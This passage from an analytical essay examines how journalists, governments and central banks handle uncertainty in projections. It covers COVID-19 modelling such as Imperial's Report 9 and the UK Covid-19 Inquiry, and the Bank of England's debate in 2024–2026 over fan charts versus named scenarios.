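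These studies show that journalists often mention uncertainty but seldom depict it in graphics. The researchers did not compare each article with the projection it reported, so the studies do not show how often an article kept a range that the modellers had published.

### Why do chart-makers and editors leave it out?

Many people who leave uncertainty out of their charts believe they should include it. Hullman surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others and interviewed 13 influential designers, five of them in journalism. About three-quarters of those surveyed had shown uncertainty at least once in the previous year. But more than a third had shown it in 10% or fewer of their charts, and nearly half had planned to include it in a chart and then left it out.

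The most common reason for leaving out uncertainty, given by 53 of 85 respondents, was that they did not want to confuse or overwhelm viewers. Forty had no access to the information, and 22 didn't know how to calculate it. Only 15 worried that showing uncertainty would make the data seem questionable, a fear that the experiments on trust mostly do not support. Hullman recruited respondents through Twitter and warns that they were probably more interested in uncertainty than most chart-makers, so these figures are only a rough guide.

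In the interviews, one journalist said editors sometimes want to remove uncertainty because "we're going to lose views on this". Laura Helmuth, then an editor at *The Washington Post*, told the National Academy of Sciences colloquium that reporters have so much to explain that uncertainty is "a battle that we often put off". She thought journalists were improving. They had also learned to be careful because the tobacco industry had exploited uncertainty about the effects of smoking.

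Another journalist told Hullman that part of the job was to make sure information was "not so iffy" that it needed a statement of uncertainty. That standard makes sense for a measured trend that is much larger than its likely error, but it works less well for projections, because even a sound model can produce a very wide range.

Some chart-makers were afraid of publishing a range that turned out to be wrong. "If I put a number on it, what if I'm wrong?" one asked. Hullman notes that none of them mentioned that a single figure suggests more precision than a range.

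One respondent left out the uncertainty because it "seemed too big". If others do the same, projections reported without a range may sometimes be the most uncertain ones. A journalist said sarcastically that their news organisation showed uncertainty only "when we want to conclude the opposite". This single remark is weak evidence, but it describes a form of cherry-picking that readers would find hard to spot, in which an outlet shows the range for an unwelcome trend and omits it for a welcome one.

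Competition may also lead journalists to leave ranges out of their coverage. In *How media narratives can be used in Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, Molina-Perez, Lempert and Wong (2024) list three influences on whether journalists include uncertainty: how uncertain they think the field is, what they think their audience expects, and what other outlets have published. A newspaper that prints "400 to 1,600 beds" may look less well informed than a rival that prints "1,000". Similarly, one of Hullman's respondents said politicians saw charts with uncertainty as less valid because other analysts never included it. Each outlet may therefore have a reason to omit the range even if all of them would prefer to print it.

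### Revisions: failure or routine update?

Journalists who regularly cover science are more likely to treat revisions as normal. Capurro, Jardine and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, analysed 1,143 news and opinion articles published in seven Canadian newspapers between March and mid-July 2020. They coded passages on themes such as evidence, changing guidelines and disagreement among experts. Specialist health and science reporters understood that advice changes with the evidence. Commentators and reporters from other fields often presented the changes as incompetence or complacency.

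The clearest examples concerned face masks, so the finding may not apply fully to projections. But it could, because the reporters most likely to see a revision as a failure wrote most of the news about models. Of the 148 articles about epidemic models, all from April 2020, these non-specialist reporters wrote 102 and specialists wrote 19. Most of the rest were columns, editorials and agency reports.

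Some articles presented models as a source of hope, while others treated them as no more reliable than horoscopes. When Ontario published a projection of 3,000 to 15,000 deaths, Brian Pallister, the premier of Manitoba, dismissed it as "conjecture". But some non-specialists explained projections well. Chantal Hébert, a political columnist at the *Toronto Star*, compared them to polls in the middle of an election campaign, which nobody treats as final. The comparison prepares readers for revisions but leaves out the projections' assumptions.

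Tönsfeuerborn (2021), in *We don't know yet, but that's quite usual*, asks whether German online news articles about COVID-19 presented uncertainty as normal in science, as a problem or as a scandal.

The Center for Health Journalism's *How journalists are searching for certainty during uncertain times*, a commentary from April 2020, is more positive about the press. Its author, who worked at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American modelling group, gave journalists a B+ for covering uncertainty in the pandemic, up from about a C before it. The commentary praised the Associated Press for printing an IHME range of 49,431 to 136,401 deaths and explaining why the range had changed. The author selected these examples and was employed by the group that produced the projections.

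The commentary also misreports a range, although its author was at a modelling institute and was writing about how to explain ranges. The Associated Press had reported that the new range was about 87,000 deaths wide and the previous one nearly 138,000. The commentary described this as a "range of 87,000 to 138,000 projected American deaths", treating the two widths as the ends of one range.

### Does the press favour the high end?

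None of these content analyses recorded which end of a range journalists chose, and none focused on climate projections. Walsh's remark that journalists go for the extremes, and the swine flu headlines that followed, suggest that the press prefers high figures, but the analyses quote examples of journalists using the low end as well as the high end.

Gal and Geiger list an alarming headline in *The Sun* from May 2020 that began "GRIM TOLL" and said that British deaths could be 45,000, nearly double the official figure. (This was an estimate of the current toll, not a projection.) Capurro and colleagues quote a hopeful *Toronto Star* article about Ontario's modelling, which reported that distancing could save 4,400 lives and, "in precise numbers", put the province on track to reduce the death toll by 73%.

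Those two figures imply about 6,000 deaths without the measures and 1,600 with them, so the hopeful story depended on an alarming projection. The number of lives saved is the difference between two uncertain projections, but the quoted passage gives no range for it. Journalists can use the same high projection in a frightening story or a reassuring one.

Leaving out the range can also make a danger look smaller. Molina-Perez and colleagues cite research showing that the media often present scientific claims as more certain than scientists would, which can lead people to underestimate risks. If a newspaper prints only a central estimate of 1,000 beds, its readers won't know that the region might need 1,600.

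Politics can also influence the choice. Manski used the term "model shopping" for advocates' search for a model that supports their views. The Tow Center report describes a *New York Times* piece that modelled an early end to restrictions during the vaccine rollout and concluded that "vaccines alone are not enough". The report describes this as a way to argue for a preferred policy, and a writer who wanted restrictions to end sooner could do the same with milder assumptions. In the *National Post*, the economics columnist Terence Corcoran expected governments to put justifying their restrictions ahead of a balanced review of the science. A writer who shares that suspicion has a reason to doubt the high figures, but Corcoran's column is not evidence that the newspaper printed low ones.

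An outlet with no political preference can still mislead readers by always choosing the most striking figure. Suppose five teams publish unbiased central estimates of hospital demand, normally distributed around a true value of 1,000 beds with a standard deviation of 200. The highest of the five will average about 1,230, so a newspaper that always prints it will overstate demand by about 23% on average.

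The team with the highest estimate will also probably lower it later. If the error in its next estimate is independent of the first, the new figure has a five in six chance of being lower. The newspaper can then run a second story, about modellers cutting their forecast. An outlet that always prints the lowest figure will report about 770 beds on average, and will more often have to report that things are worse than the experts thought.

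## How were COVID-19 projections read by governments and newspapers?

Studies of news coverage rarely compare an article with the projection behind it. Some COVID-19 projections allow this comparison because the original papers are public and an official inquiry later questioned the people who wrote and used them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, its November 2025 report on political decision-making, finds that British ministers often mistook modelled scenarios for forecasts.

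Most of the modelling the British government received came from SPI-M-O, a group of specialists who compared the work of several university teams. Their results went to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), and from there to ministers.

### A worst case close to the default

British planners had relied on reasonable worst-case figures for years, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* lists those in the national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019. The Inquiry defines a reasonable worst case as the worst that could realistically happen if nobody took countermeasures. Someone who hears only "worst case" will probably think of a severe disease, overlook the lack of countermeasures, and assume that the whole scenario is unlikely.

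The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* states that all four UK governments knew the reasonable worst case in February 2020 but failed to act with urgency. In that scenario, the virus would infect as many as 80% of people and cause very many deaths. The Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, called February "a lost month". On 16 March, modellers at Imperial College London published a projection in which 81% of the population caught the virus. It used their baseline estimate of how contagious the virus was and assumed that nobody did anything about it. The infection figure in the "worst case" was therefore roughly what Imperial's modellers expected if nothing changed.

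In 2020, the label "reasonable worst case" made a likely outcome seem remote. Hine had made the opposite complaint about the 2009 swine flu pandemic, that the worst case was much less likely than "reasonable" implied.

Evidence from Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, suggests that the label also obscured what modellers thought. As Oliver reported for openDemocracy, Medley said the group was clear by late February that the epidemic would overwhelm the National Health Service, but needed help from clinicians to work out by how much. The minutes of the SAGE meeting on 25 February recorded only that the health service needed some reasonable worst-case planning. When a lawyer for the Inquiry asked why the modellers hadn't said what they thought, Medley replied that this was a question for whoever wrote the minutes. He was speaking long after the event and had a reputation to protect. But if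 he remembered correctly, officials who read the minutes mistook what the modellers expected to happen for something that only might happen.

Worst-case estimates also spread from one government to another. The Welsh Government had no model of its own at first, so it took about 5% of UK estimates to get rough figures based on worst cases for pandemic influenza. This scaling gives a Welsh death toll, but not its likelihood.

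### Report 9 and the 2.2 million

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) published the Imperial projection of 16 March in *Report 9*. They simulated individual people in households, schools and workplaces to compare mitigation, which would slow the epidemic without stopping it, with suppression, which would push the reproduction number below one. As a baseline, they also ran the model with no controls and no change in behaviour, which projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

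Ferguson and colleagues called this baseline, in which neither governments nor individuals respond to the epidemic, "unlikely". Elsewhere in the report they wrote that people would very probably change their behaviour even if governments did nothing. The baseline death projections, 510,000 for Great Britain and 2.2 million for the United States, do not appear in the report's summary or discussion, which compare mitigation with suppression and favour suppression. The team projected that even the best mitigation policy would leave about 250,000 dead in Great Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States.

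The press reported the larger number more widely, often without saying that it applied only if there were no control measures and people did not change their behaviour. Healthcare Purchasing News, for example, ran the headline *COVID-19 predicted to infect 81% of U.S. population* above an article that gave the figure of 2.2 million deaths. Ferguson and colleagues were partly to blame for the wording, because they had written "we predict" about a scenario they thought unlikely.

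The report gave no range for the American figure, although it contained the material for one. For Great Britain, it listed deaths over two years for four values of R₀, the initial reproduction number. The ranges in the table below depend on the number of intensive care cases at which the government reimposes distancing and, in the last column, closes schools.

| R₀ | No controls or change in behaviour | Case isolation, household quarantine and distancing | The same measures plus school and university closures |
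|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 44,000–47,000 | 5,600–26,000 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 61,000–68,000 | 6,900–31,000 |
| 2.4 (baseline) | 510,000 | 85,000–98,000 | 8,700–39,000 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 110,000–120,000 | 12,000–48,000 |

The share of infected people who die was a larger source of uncertainty than R₀. Ferguson and colleagues estimated it at 0.9%, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.4%. Deaths in the model rise in proportion to this share, so applying the interval to the projection of 2.2 million deaths gives a range of about 1.0 to 3.4 million. This range includes only part of what Zelner and colleagues call parameter uncertainty, and none of the uncertainty about the model's structure.

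A range would probably not have changed the choice between mitigation and suppression. At the lowest R₀, an uncontrolled epidemic would have needed 130,000 intensive care beds at its peak, and Great Britain had about 5,000. Even under the best mitigation policy, demand would have been at least eight times capacity. But anyone weighing the lives saved by a lockdown against the harm it would do, which the report deliberately left out, needed the range. If the virus killed 0.4% of those infected instead of 0.9%, the same lockdown would save fewer than half as many lives.

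Some specialists noticed the problem. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID19 mortality and healthcare demand*, an appraisal from Johns Hopkins University's Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium, advised readers to take the uncertain parameters into account and to be cautious about applying the results elsewhere.

The prime minister's staff seem to have understood that the projected deaths assumed no restrictions. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes photographs of whiteboards in 10 Downing Street from March 2020. One graph showed more than 100,000 people dying in hospital corridors if the virus ran its course without restrictions. It gave a lower limit but no upper one. Staff were unlikely to mistake it for a forecast of what would happen under a lockdown.

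Until that month ministers had seen little modelling of lockdowns. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry that the group had been slow to study them in detail because it was unclear whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. A set of scenarios can therefore omit an option because modellers are unsure it is politically acceptable, and the uncertainty bands on the other scenarios will not show that it is missing.

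#### Judging the figure afterwards

Later writers have treated the British figure as a fact about what would have happened. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), which questions whether the restrictions were worth their cost, subtracts recorded deaths from half a million and gets about 300,000 lives potentially saved. The half-million figure assumed that people would not change their behaviour voluntarily, so the subtraction also credits official measures with preventing deaths that people would have avoided by staying at home of their own accord. The high count works against the article's own argument, because it makes the restrictions look like better value, so this isn't cherry-picking.

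The subtraction implies about 200,000 recorded deaths. A critic can make Report 9 look alarmist by comparing that figure with 510,000, or complacent by comparing it with the suppression columns in the table, where no figure is above 120,000. Neither comparison is fair, because Britain did not follow either path exactly, the recorded deaths cover more than two years, and vaccines arrived in the meantime.

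### Two projections for the United States

American readers soon saw projections much lower than Imperial's 2.2 million deaths. The IHME range that the Associated Press printed in April 2020 had an upper end of about 136,000, roughly one-sixteenth of Imperial's figure. Readers comparing the two could easily conclude that Imperial's team was more pessimistic than IHME's.

The projection of 2.2 million deaths assumed no controls, whereas the IHME's lower range assumed restrictions, which many American states had imposed by April. Politicians would have quoted the same IHME numbers whether they chose them for being lower or for being closer to the policy in force. To show that politicians had picked the model because it was more optimistic, a critic would need to compare it with other models that assumed similar restrictions over a similar period, and show that the politicians knew about those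 models.

The IHME's uncertainty range had narrowed by more than a third since the previous update. A politician who quoted only the central estimate would have left out both the range and its narrowing.

### Worst cases and Britain's second lockdown

SPI-M-O replaced its worst-case scenarios as evidence came in. Its *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario, 30 July 2020* (2020) came ten weeks after its *COVID-19 reasonable worst-case planning scenario, 21 May 2020* (2020). SAGE agreed both papers, and each came with a note that it assessed the evidence at the time of writing.

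In the autumn modellers drew up a further series of scenarios, which the Inquiry describes as drafts. The government used these drafts to help justify to the public a second lockdown, which it decided on at the end of October. When deaths did not follow the worst-case paths, newspapers and some politicians heavily criticised the modellers for getting their "predictions" wrong. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College told the Inquiry that critics portrayed modellers as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers". Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, said that scenarios "were not presented as predictions" but that people often interpreted them that way.

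This kind of worst-case scenario assumes no countermeasures, so deaths after the lockdown could not show whether it had been right or wrong. The government therefore had no grounds for counting the whole gap between projected and actual deaths as lives saved. Critics could fairly test the scenario only against deaths that occurred after modellers produced it and before the restrictions began to affect the death toll.

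An old scenario can go wrong quickly. In an invented example, projected deaths start at 100 a day and double every two weeks, reaching 400 after four weeks and 1,600 after eight. If deaths really double every three weeks, the true figures are about 250 and 640. The gap at week four is already a clear sign that the projected growth is too fast. A minister who presents the old scenario then, when newer data are available, has less excuse than one who presented it at the start.

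A government can reasonably lock down to guard against a worst case it doesn't expect, just as a household insures against fire. It may decide that even a one in ten chance of hospitals collapsing is too high. But it then has to explain that this risk is its reason for acting. If people take the worst case as a forecast, the argument for restrictions sounds stronger at first but weaker a month later, a pattern that Kreps and Kriner's experiments on alarming language also suggest.

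A paper on the winter of 2020–21, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, stated its conditions more carefully. It estimated that without any intervention there could be an additional 97,000 direct COVID-19 deaths between December and March, and up to 76,000 more because hospitals had run out of capacity. The paper described this outcome as epidemiologically possible but implausible, since doing nothing was not government policy. It also warned that the toll could be worse because the estimates did not explicitly allow for a new, more transmissible variant. Even so, a journalist could easily have added the two figures and printed "173,000 deaths", combining an estimate with an upper limit.

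Boris Johnson, the prime minister, also sought other opinions that autumn. On 20 September he met a group that included scientists who dissented from the official advice and Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell. One of the dissenters, Carl Heneghan of the University of Oxford, kept speaking to Johnson and his advisers until 1 November. The Inquiry treats such meetings as a useful source of challenge, while a critic might say Johnson was looking for a milder view. It would help to know whether he sought dissent as actively when the official advice suited him.

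### Omicron and the missing column

When the Omicron variant emerged in the winter of 2021, modellers were very unsure how many people it would infect and how ill it would make them. The table shows why both matter. It uses invented figures for daily hospital admissions and starts from an earlier wave that peaked at 1,000 a day.

| | As severe as before | Half as severe | A quarter as severe |
|---|---|---|---|
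| As many infections | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Twice as many | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Four times as many | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

A team that assumes unchanged severity might project 1,000 to 4,000 hospital admissions a day, while one that also models milder disease might project 250 to 4,000. A newspaper that prints "up to 4,000" would run the same headline for both. But if hospitals can cope with 900 admissions a day, the first range implies that the government must act in every case, while the second implies that the decision depends on severity.

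Modellers can reasonably argue for first assuming that severity is unchanged, because data on hospital patients arrive later than data on infections, and wrongly guessing that the variant is mild could lead to more deaths. But ministers then can't see how much of the projected harm comes from that assumption. Modellers who leave out the milder columns should say so, and explain why, next to the range.

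Omicron turned out to be less severe and much more transmissible. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), which reprints part of the Inquiry's findings, reports that an estimated 5 million people in the UK were infected at the peak and that more than 30,000 died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022. The Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025) also gives the 30,000 figure and notes that most of those who died were vaccinated. People who had heard only that the variant was mild would have expected far fewer deaths.

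These deaths are a poor test of any particular scenario, because they are spread over eight months, which makes them weak evidence of how high the peak was, and because the government had sped up its booster programme in response to the variant. The Inquiry also found that the approach of all four governments in the second half of 2021 carried an element of risk, because a variant might have escaped people's immunity. A good outcome would not show whether a minister who relied on the bottom of a range had good evidence for it or was lucky.

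According to *The role of models in the covid-19 pandemic* (Steinberg, Balicer and colleagues, 2022), limits on entry at Israel's main airport delayed the Omicron wave. This gave Israeli modellers time to use data from countries that the variant had reached earlier, where modellers had to rely on assumptions. The Israeli predictions played a role in the decision to avoid another lockdown in January 2022. By the end of the first week of that month, another Israeli team had accurately forecast the rise in infections and the date of the peak. Both accounts come largely from the modellers. Israel's decision contrasts with Britain's second lockdown because the Israeli government used a model to justify doing less.

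### What ministers understood

The Inquiry concludes that ministers failed to grasp the difference between forecasts and scenarios. Some of its evidence comes from evening notes by Patrick Vallance, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser. He wrote in June 2020 that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand", and in July that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Hadley and colleagues had heard that policymakers in Britain found doubling times easier than the reproduction number, which may still be true of most of them despite Johnson's difficulty.

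These notes give a scientist's view and were written privately at the end of long days. Matthew Keeling, a modeller at the University of Warwick, told the Inquiry that politicians asked questions far beyond the scope of any model, and that modellers struggled to explain the subtleties and uncertainties of their work.

To reduce misunderstandings, the modellers wrote explanatory papers, and two of them joined the government's Covid-19 Taskforce part-time. Angela McLean, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, briefed journalists and often attended the Taskforce's meetings from January 2021 to answer questions. The Inquiry finds that the misunderstandings still persisted throughout the pandemic. It recommends a short training module on core scientific and modelling concepts, which governments could give to decision-makers and communications staff at the start of an emergency.

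Training is cheap and may help, but there is little evidence that it does. The proposal rests on witnesses' accounts of what went wrong, and nobody has tested whether a training module would have prevented it. In Gustafsson and colleagues' experiment, explaining how to read a table only slightly reduced people's bias towards their own views. A busy minister may also forget a lesson, as Vallance thought Johnson did with the different types of COVID-19 test. And training won't stop politicians who know that a figure is a worst case and use it anyway because it is persuasive.

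### The Inquiry's own modelled figure

The Inquiry later made a similar mistake. It wrote in the executive summary of its report that modelling had "established" that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The percentage came from Ferguson's evidence and a paper by Knock and colleagues. The Inquiry calculated the 23,000 by subtracting the modelled deaths from the actual deaths.

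In a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected that the wording overstated confidence in the 48% figure and could mislead the public. It did not dispute the Inquiry's conclusions about lockdowns. The 23,000 and 48% figures together imply about 48,000 actual deaths, so each percentage point represents about 480 deaths. An error of ten points in either direction would change the result by almost 5,000 deaths, and readers of the summary could not tell whether errors of that size were likely.

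The regulator also found that the summary had misdescribed the scenario by presenting the 23,000 as the effect of starting the mandatory lockdown a week earlier. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that, in the model, the voluntary measures of 16 March also started a week earlier. Starting only the lockdown earlier would presumably have saved fewer people.

The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted part of this in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He conceded that "established" was too definitive and that the summary had not sufficiently expressed the uncertainty. The main report had used "estimated" and "could have". He was less willing to concede the point about the scenario, because Knock and colleagues had not made clear what their model assumed. He added that the finding about an earlier lockdown rested on all the evidence, and that the Inquiry had introduced stronger checks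 on statistics in its summaries.

Some newspapers restored the doubt that the summary had removed. The Irish Times' headline was that an earlier lockdown "may have saved 23,000 lives", and the agency story in Arab News' *UK Covid inquiry says thousands of lives could have been saved* (2025) opened with deaths that "could have been prevented". Both still attributed the whole effect to the lockdown, as the summary had, but they had little way of knowing that this was wrong, since even the regulator had to ask Ferguson what the scenario was.

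### Missing, ignored and selective ranges

Critics of all these episodes tend to say that someone "ignored the uncertainty", which can mean several things. The simplest is that readers never received a range, as with Report 9's figure for the United States and the 23,000 in the Inquiry's summary. This was also partly true of SAGE's minutes, which gave ministers a consensus view and left out minority opinions. SAGE had adopted this approach after Hine recommended, in her review of the swine flu response, that ministers receive a single rounded statement of the science.

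The Inquiry thinks that, on balance, the consensus approach worked. Jonathan Van-Tam, then England's Deputy Chief Medical Officer, argued that a prime minister faced with a range of expert opinions would ask which one to listen to. But SAGE only occasionally said how confident it was in its statements, and Whitty said it should have done so more thoroughly from the beginning. The Inquiry wants SAGE to record in future minutes how confident it is and what causes the uncertainty.

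In other cases officials received a range and paid little attention to it. Michael McBride, Northern Ireland's Chief Medical Officer, tried to give ministers a range of estimates for cases and hospital admissions. His colleague Ian Young, a scientific adviser, said decision-makers still looked for certainty at times. Scottish advisers reported that people sometimes overlooked the uncertainty in models, and that highlighting it went against the usual preference for "a single best prediction". These accounts are the best evidence in the record of something like variance neglect, but they come from advisers describing other people, and none gives an example of a decision that would have been different if ministers had noticed how wide the range was.

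Selective use of projections is the most serious charge and the hardest to prove. The clearest possible example is the use of draft worst cases to justify the second lockdown, because the government showed the public an extreme in support of a decision it had already made. Proving the charge would require evidence that ministers had more likely projections and chose to leave them out. Ministers who honestly mistook the worst case for a forecast would have shown the public the same projections. The Inquiry found that ministers often made this mistake, which is embarrassing for them but weakens the accusation of cherry-picking.

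People who report a projection can also leave out the condition it depends on, and giving a range doesn't prevent this. If Report 9 had projected 1.0 to 3.4 million American deaths, a headline writer could still have left out "if nobody does anything".

### What the record can't show about cause

No one can know whether the British government would have acted differently in March 2020 without the 2.2 million figure in *Report 9*, or with a range around it. The report appeared on 16 March, the same day that the government announced voluntary measures, and the mandatory lockdown followed a week later. But Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their results had already informed policy in the preceding weeks, so officials had seen them before publication. They also explained that they had changed their view of mitigation only in the few days before publication, after experience in Italy and the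 UK had doubled the estimated demand for intensive care. Ministers could also see on television what was happening in Italy's hospitals.

Kreps and Kriner could show randomly chosen people different messages about a model and compare their answers, but historians cannot observe how the British government would have decided on its second lockdown if the projections had been presented differently. The best-known episodes are also an unusual sample, because journalists and inquiries investigate projections that caused trouble. They would have had little reason to investigate a health minister who interpreted a wide range correctly and ordered the right number of beds.

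Witness statements are also weak evidence because, by the time the Inquiry heard them, scientists had reason to say they had explained the uncertainty and politicians that they had followed the advice. Stronger evidence would be the briefing exactly as the minister saw it, together with the other projections available that day and a note, made at the time, of what the minister expected.

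## Do named scenarios work better than a band?

A common alternative to an uncertainty band is a small set of named scenarios. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), an article from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that central banks increasingly use scenarios alongside their charts. In April 2026 the Bank of England published three scenarios and no central forecast, and in July it brought the central forecast back.

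### How the Bank builds a fan chart

The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), whose nine members set interest rates, starts with a central path for inflation, which is the most likely outcome if interest rates and energy prices follow the paths implied by financial markets. The width of the bands around this path is based on the errors in the Bank's past forecasts. The committee has traditionally been able to stretch the fan upwards or downwards when it thought the risks lay more on one side.

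Suppose the most likely inflation rate in a year's time is 2%, and past errors have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The 90% band then runs from about 0.4% to 3.6%. If the committee stretches the upper half of the curve to a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the most likely rate is still 2%, so a reader who looks only at the central line will see no change. But the chance that inflation will be above 2% rises to 60%, and the mean of the possible outcomes rises to about 2.4%.

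Unlike most epidemic bands, bands based on past errors include the effects of faults in the model, as long as future errors resemble past ones, which they may not in a financial crisis. Kate Barker, an MPC member from 2001 to 2010, describes the problem in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of economists' essays edited by Aikman and Barwell. In the early 2000s a critic had argued that the inflation fan charts were too wide. The financial crisis then produced outcomes that were improbable according to the charts, and the committee widened them. While Barker was a member, it never seemed the right time to say that the committee had become less uncertain.

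### Bernanke's case against the fan

The essays responded to a review of the Bank's forecasting by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The Bank of England (2024) published his review on 12 April 2024 and committed to acting on all 12 recommendations, including one to eliminate the fan charts. Bernanke argued that the charts had "weak conceptual foundations", received little public attention and conveyed little that the Bank could not say more directly. He objected in particular that the committee adjusted their width and skew with little basis in data.

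Bernanke wanted the Bank to publish selected scenarios along with the central forecast and to put less emphasis on that forecast.

The economists in Aikman and Barwell's collection disagreed about whether this would be an improvement. Barker thought the charts had probably outlived their usefulness. Financial commentators understood the central path and the skew, she wrote, but it was less clear that anyone learned much from changes in width, and a very wide fan could make less informed readers think the Bank did not know what it was doing. She also saw an advantage in scenarios, because they can separate the uncertainties that a fan combines.

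Charles Goodhart, another former MPC member, replied that so many scenarios are possible that choosing a few is even more ad hoc than drawing a fan. This is a strong answer to the complaint about weak foundations, because past errors at least give the width of a fan some basis in evidence, whereas a committee can pick three scenarios just because its members have been discussing them.

Richard Barwell, a former Bank economist, objected that interest rates should depend on the mean of all possible outcomes, which is 2.4% in the example above, not on the most likely one. Scenarios can illustrate risks on either side of the central path but can't show where the mean is. He argued that if the skew is hard to estimate, the Bank should put more work into estimating it.

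David Aikman, also formerly of the Bank, asked how anyone would hold the MPC to account. Outsiders can check whether inflation has been within a fan chart's bands as often as it should, but it isn't clear how they could check scenarios. If the Bank publishes a mild, a moderate and a severe path, almost any outcome will be fairly close to one of them.

The complaint about public attention applies to scenarios too. Sushil Wadhwani, another former committee member, pointed out that only a tiny fraction of the population reads the Bank's publications.

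### What a story can add

The Bank's main argument for scenarios is that they help explain how and why the economy might depart from the forecast. In her speech *Central bank communications and uncertainty*, Lombardelli (2025), the deputy governor for monetary policy, called fan charts powerful but said they do little to explain this. She argued that scenarios present a clear story, show how policymakers would react if those events happened, and can reach a wider audience. She also thought that the Bank's focus on one forecast had made its policymakers look more certain than they were.

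A fan that puts a 15% chance on inflation above 4%, for example, doesn't show a business what to watch for. With a scenario in which a long war keeps gas prices high and workers then win larger pay rises, the business knows to follow gas prices and wages. Lombardelli added that the main lessons for policymakers would often be directional and qualitative, which suggests that readers should not give much weight to the exact figures in a scenario.

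Her claim that scenarios reach a wider audience is harder to assess because she gave no evidence for it in the speech. People may find a scenario easier to follow and still misunderstand how likely it is.

### Three scenarios and no forecast

On 30 April 2026, during the war in Iran, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios, A, B and C, instead of a central forecast. The Monetary Policy Committee voted 8–1 to keep its interest rate at 3.75%. The only other recent report without a central forecast, published in May 2020 at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, still included a single "illustrative scenario" based on the committee's best guess.

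The scenarios varied in how far and for how long energy prices would rise, and in how strongly wages and other prices would respond, which economists call second-round effects. In *Central reservations*, a June 2026 speech, the MPC member Alan Taylor arranged the scenarios in a grid and added two more, T and M. Scenario T is what the Bank's traditional central forecast would have been, and M comes from a speech by his colleague Megan Greene.

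| Energy prices | No additional second-round effects | Moderate second-round effects | Strong second-round effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow market futures prices | A | T | |
| Stay high for longer | | B | M |
| Rise sharply and stay high | | | C |

The published scenarios change energy prices and second-round effects together, so a reader comparing A with C can't tell how much of the extra inflation comes from energy and how much from wages. Readers of an Omicron projection similarly couldn't separate infections from severity. When Taylor plotted all nine combinations, he found that energy prices explained most of the differences in the first year, while second-round effects mattered more in the second and third.

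The grid also shows that the middle scenario was not the Bank's usual forecast. T lay between A and B, and Taylor described all three as reasonably central. C was much more extreme, because Bank staff had set its energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile of the distribution implied by options prices. Taylor repeated Goodhart's warning that an odd number of scenarios can tempt people to assume, wrongly, that the middle one is central.

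#### How the press and the markets read them

Reuters (2026) reported the scenarios carefully. Its same-day summary explained that the Bank had moved away from a single forecast, then described each scenario, starting with its assumptions. In Scenario A, for instance, households cut spending by more than their incomes would suggest, and inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% before falling to slightly below 2%. Many epidemic projections were reported less well, with their conditions often left out of the headline. But the Reuters summary was written for financial readers, so it is weak evidence of how general newspapers handled the scenarios.

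Traders had to weigh the three scenarios against each other, because a price is a single number. *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026), a note published the following day by the investment bank Peel Hunt, reported that traders expected 2.6 rate rises by the end of the year, down from 3. The implied chance of a rise in June fell from 70% to about 60%. Traders had therefore formed their own view of the probabilities, although the vote and the Bank's other statements on the day of the report will also have influenced them.

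By the July meeting, at least one commentator had chosen a scenario. LiveSquawk's *BoE Set To Hold Rates As Markets Focus On Vote Split* quoted her as saying that "the economy currently sits in Scenario B". The inflation figures gave little basis for choosing B over A, because the Bank of England's projection for the first six months was consistent with both, and the two differed mainly later. Matching events to a scenario is a sensible way to use it, and she may have had good reasons for her choice, but anyone who chose B in July was accepting a view of wages in 2027 and 2028 that no data could yet confirm.

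The main weakness of scenarios without probabilities is that readers who need one number will supply the missing probabilities themselves. They may pick the middle scenario, the one closest to the latest news or the one that suits them, or they may treat all the scenarios as equally likely. A labelled fan chart at least shows them that the edges are less likely than the middle.

### Taylor's defence of the centre

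Taylor welcomed scenarios as a supplement but argued that they can't replace a central forecast. He said they provide no overall probability distribution and can't anchor expectations by giving households and firms a common view of where inflation is heading. If the Bank doesn't supply such a view, markets and commentators will supply their own. Traders' behaviour in April fits this prediction, though traders also disagree with the Bank when it does publish a forecast.

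He also argued that the central forecast still exists when the Bank leaves it out. Staff build each scenario by changing something in a baseline, so an error in the baseline carries over into all of them. Someone shown only the scenarios can't check the baseline for errors. Removing the fan chart doesn't remove the uncertainty either: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there".

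Taylor conceded that the Bank had built its fan charts badly at times, mixing statistics from past errors with ad hoc judgements. He thought it could improve them and also give some guidance on how probable its scenarios were. His position is therefore closer to Lombardelli's than the contrast between fan charts and scenarios suggests. Both wanted the public to see a baseline and some alternatives, and they differed mainly over how prominent the baseline should be.

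### The central projection returns

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* contained a central projection, which most of the MPC accepted as a reasonable baseline, and two scenarios named "milder" and "adverse". The table gives annual inflation in each.

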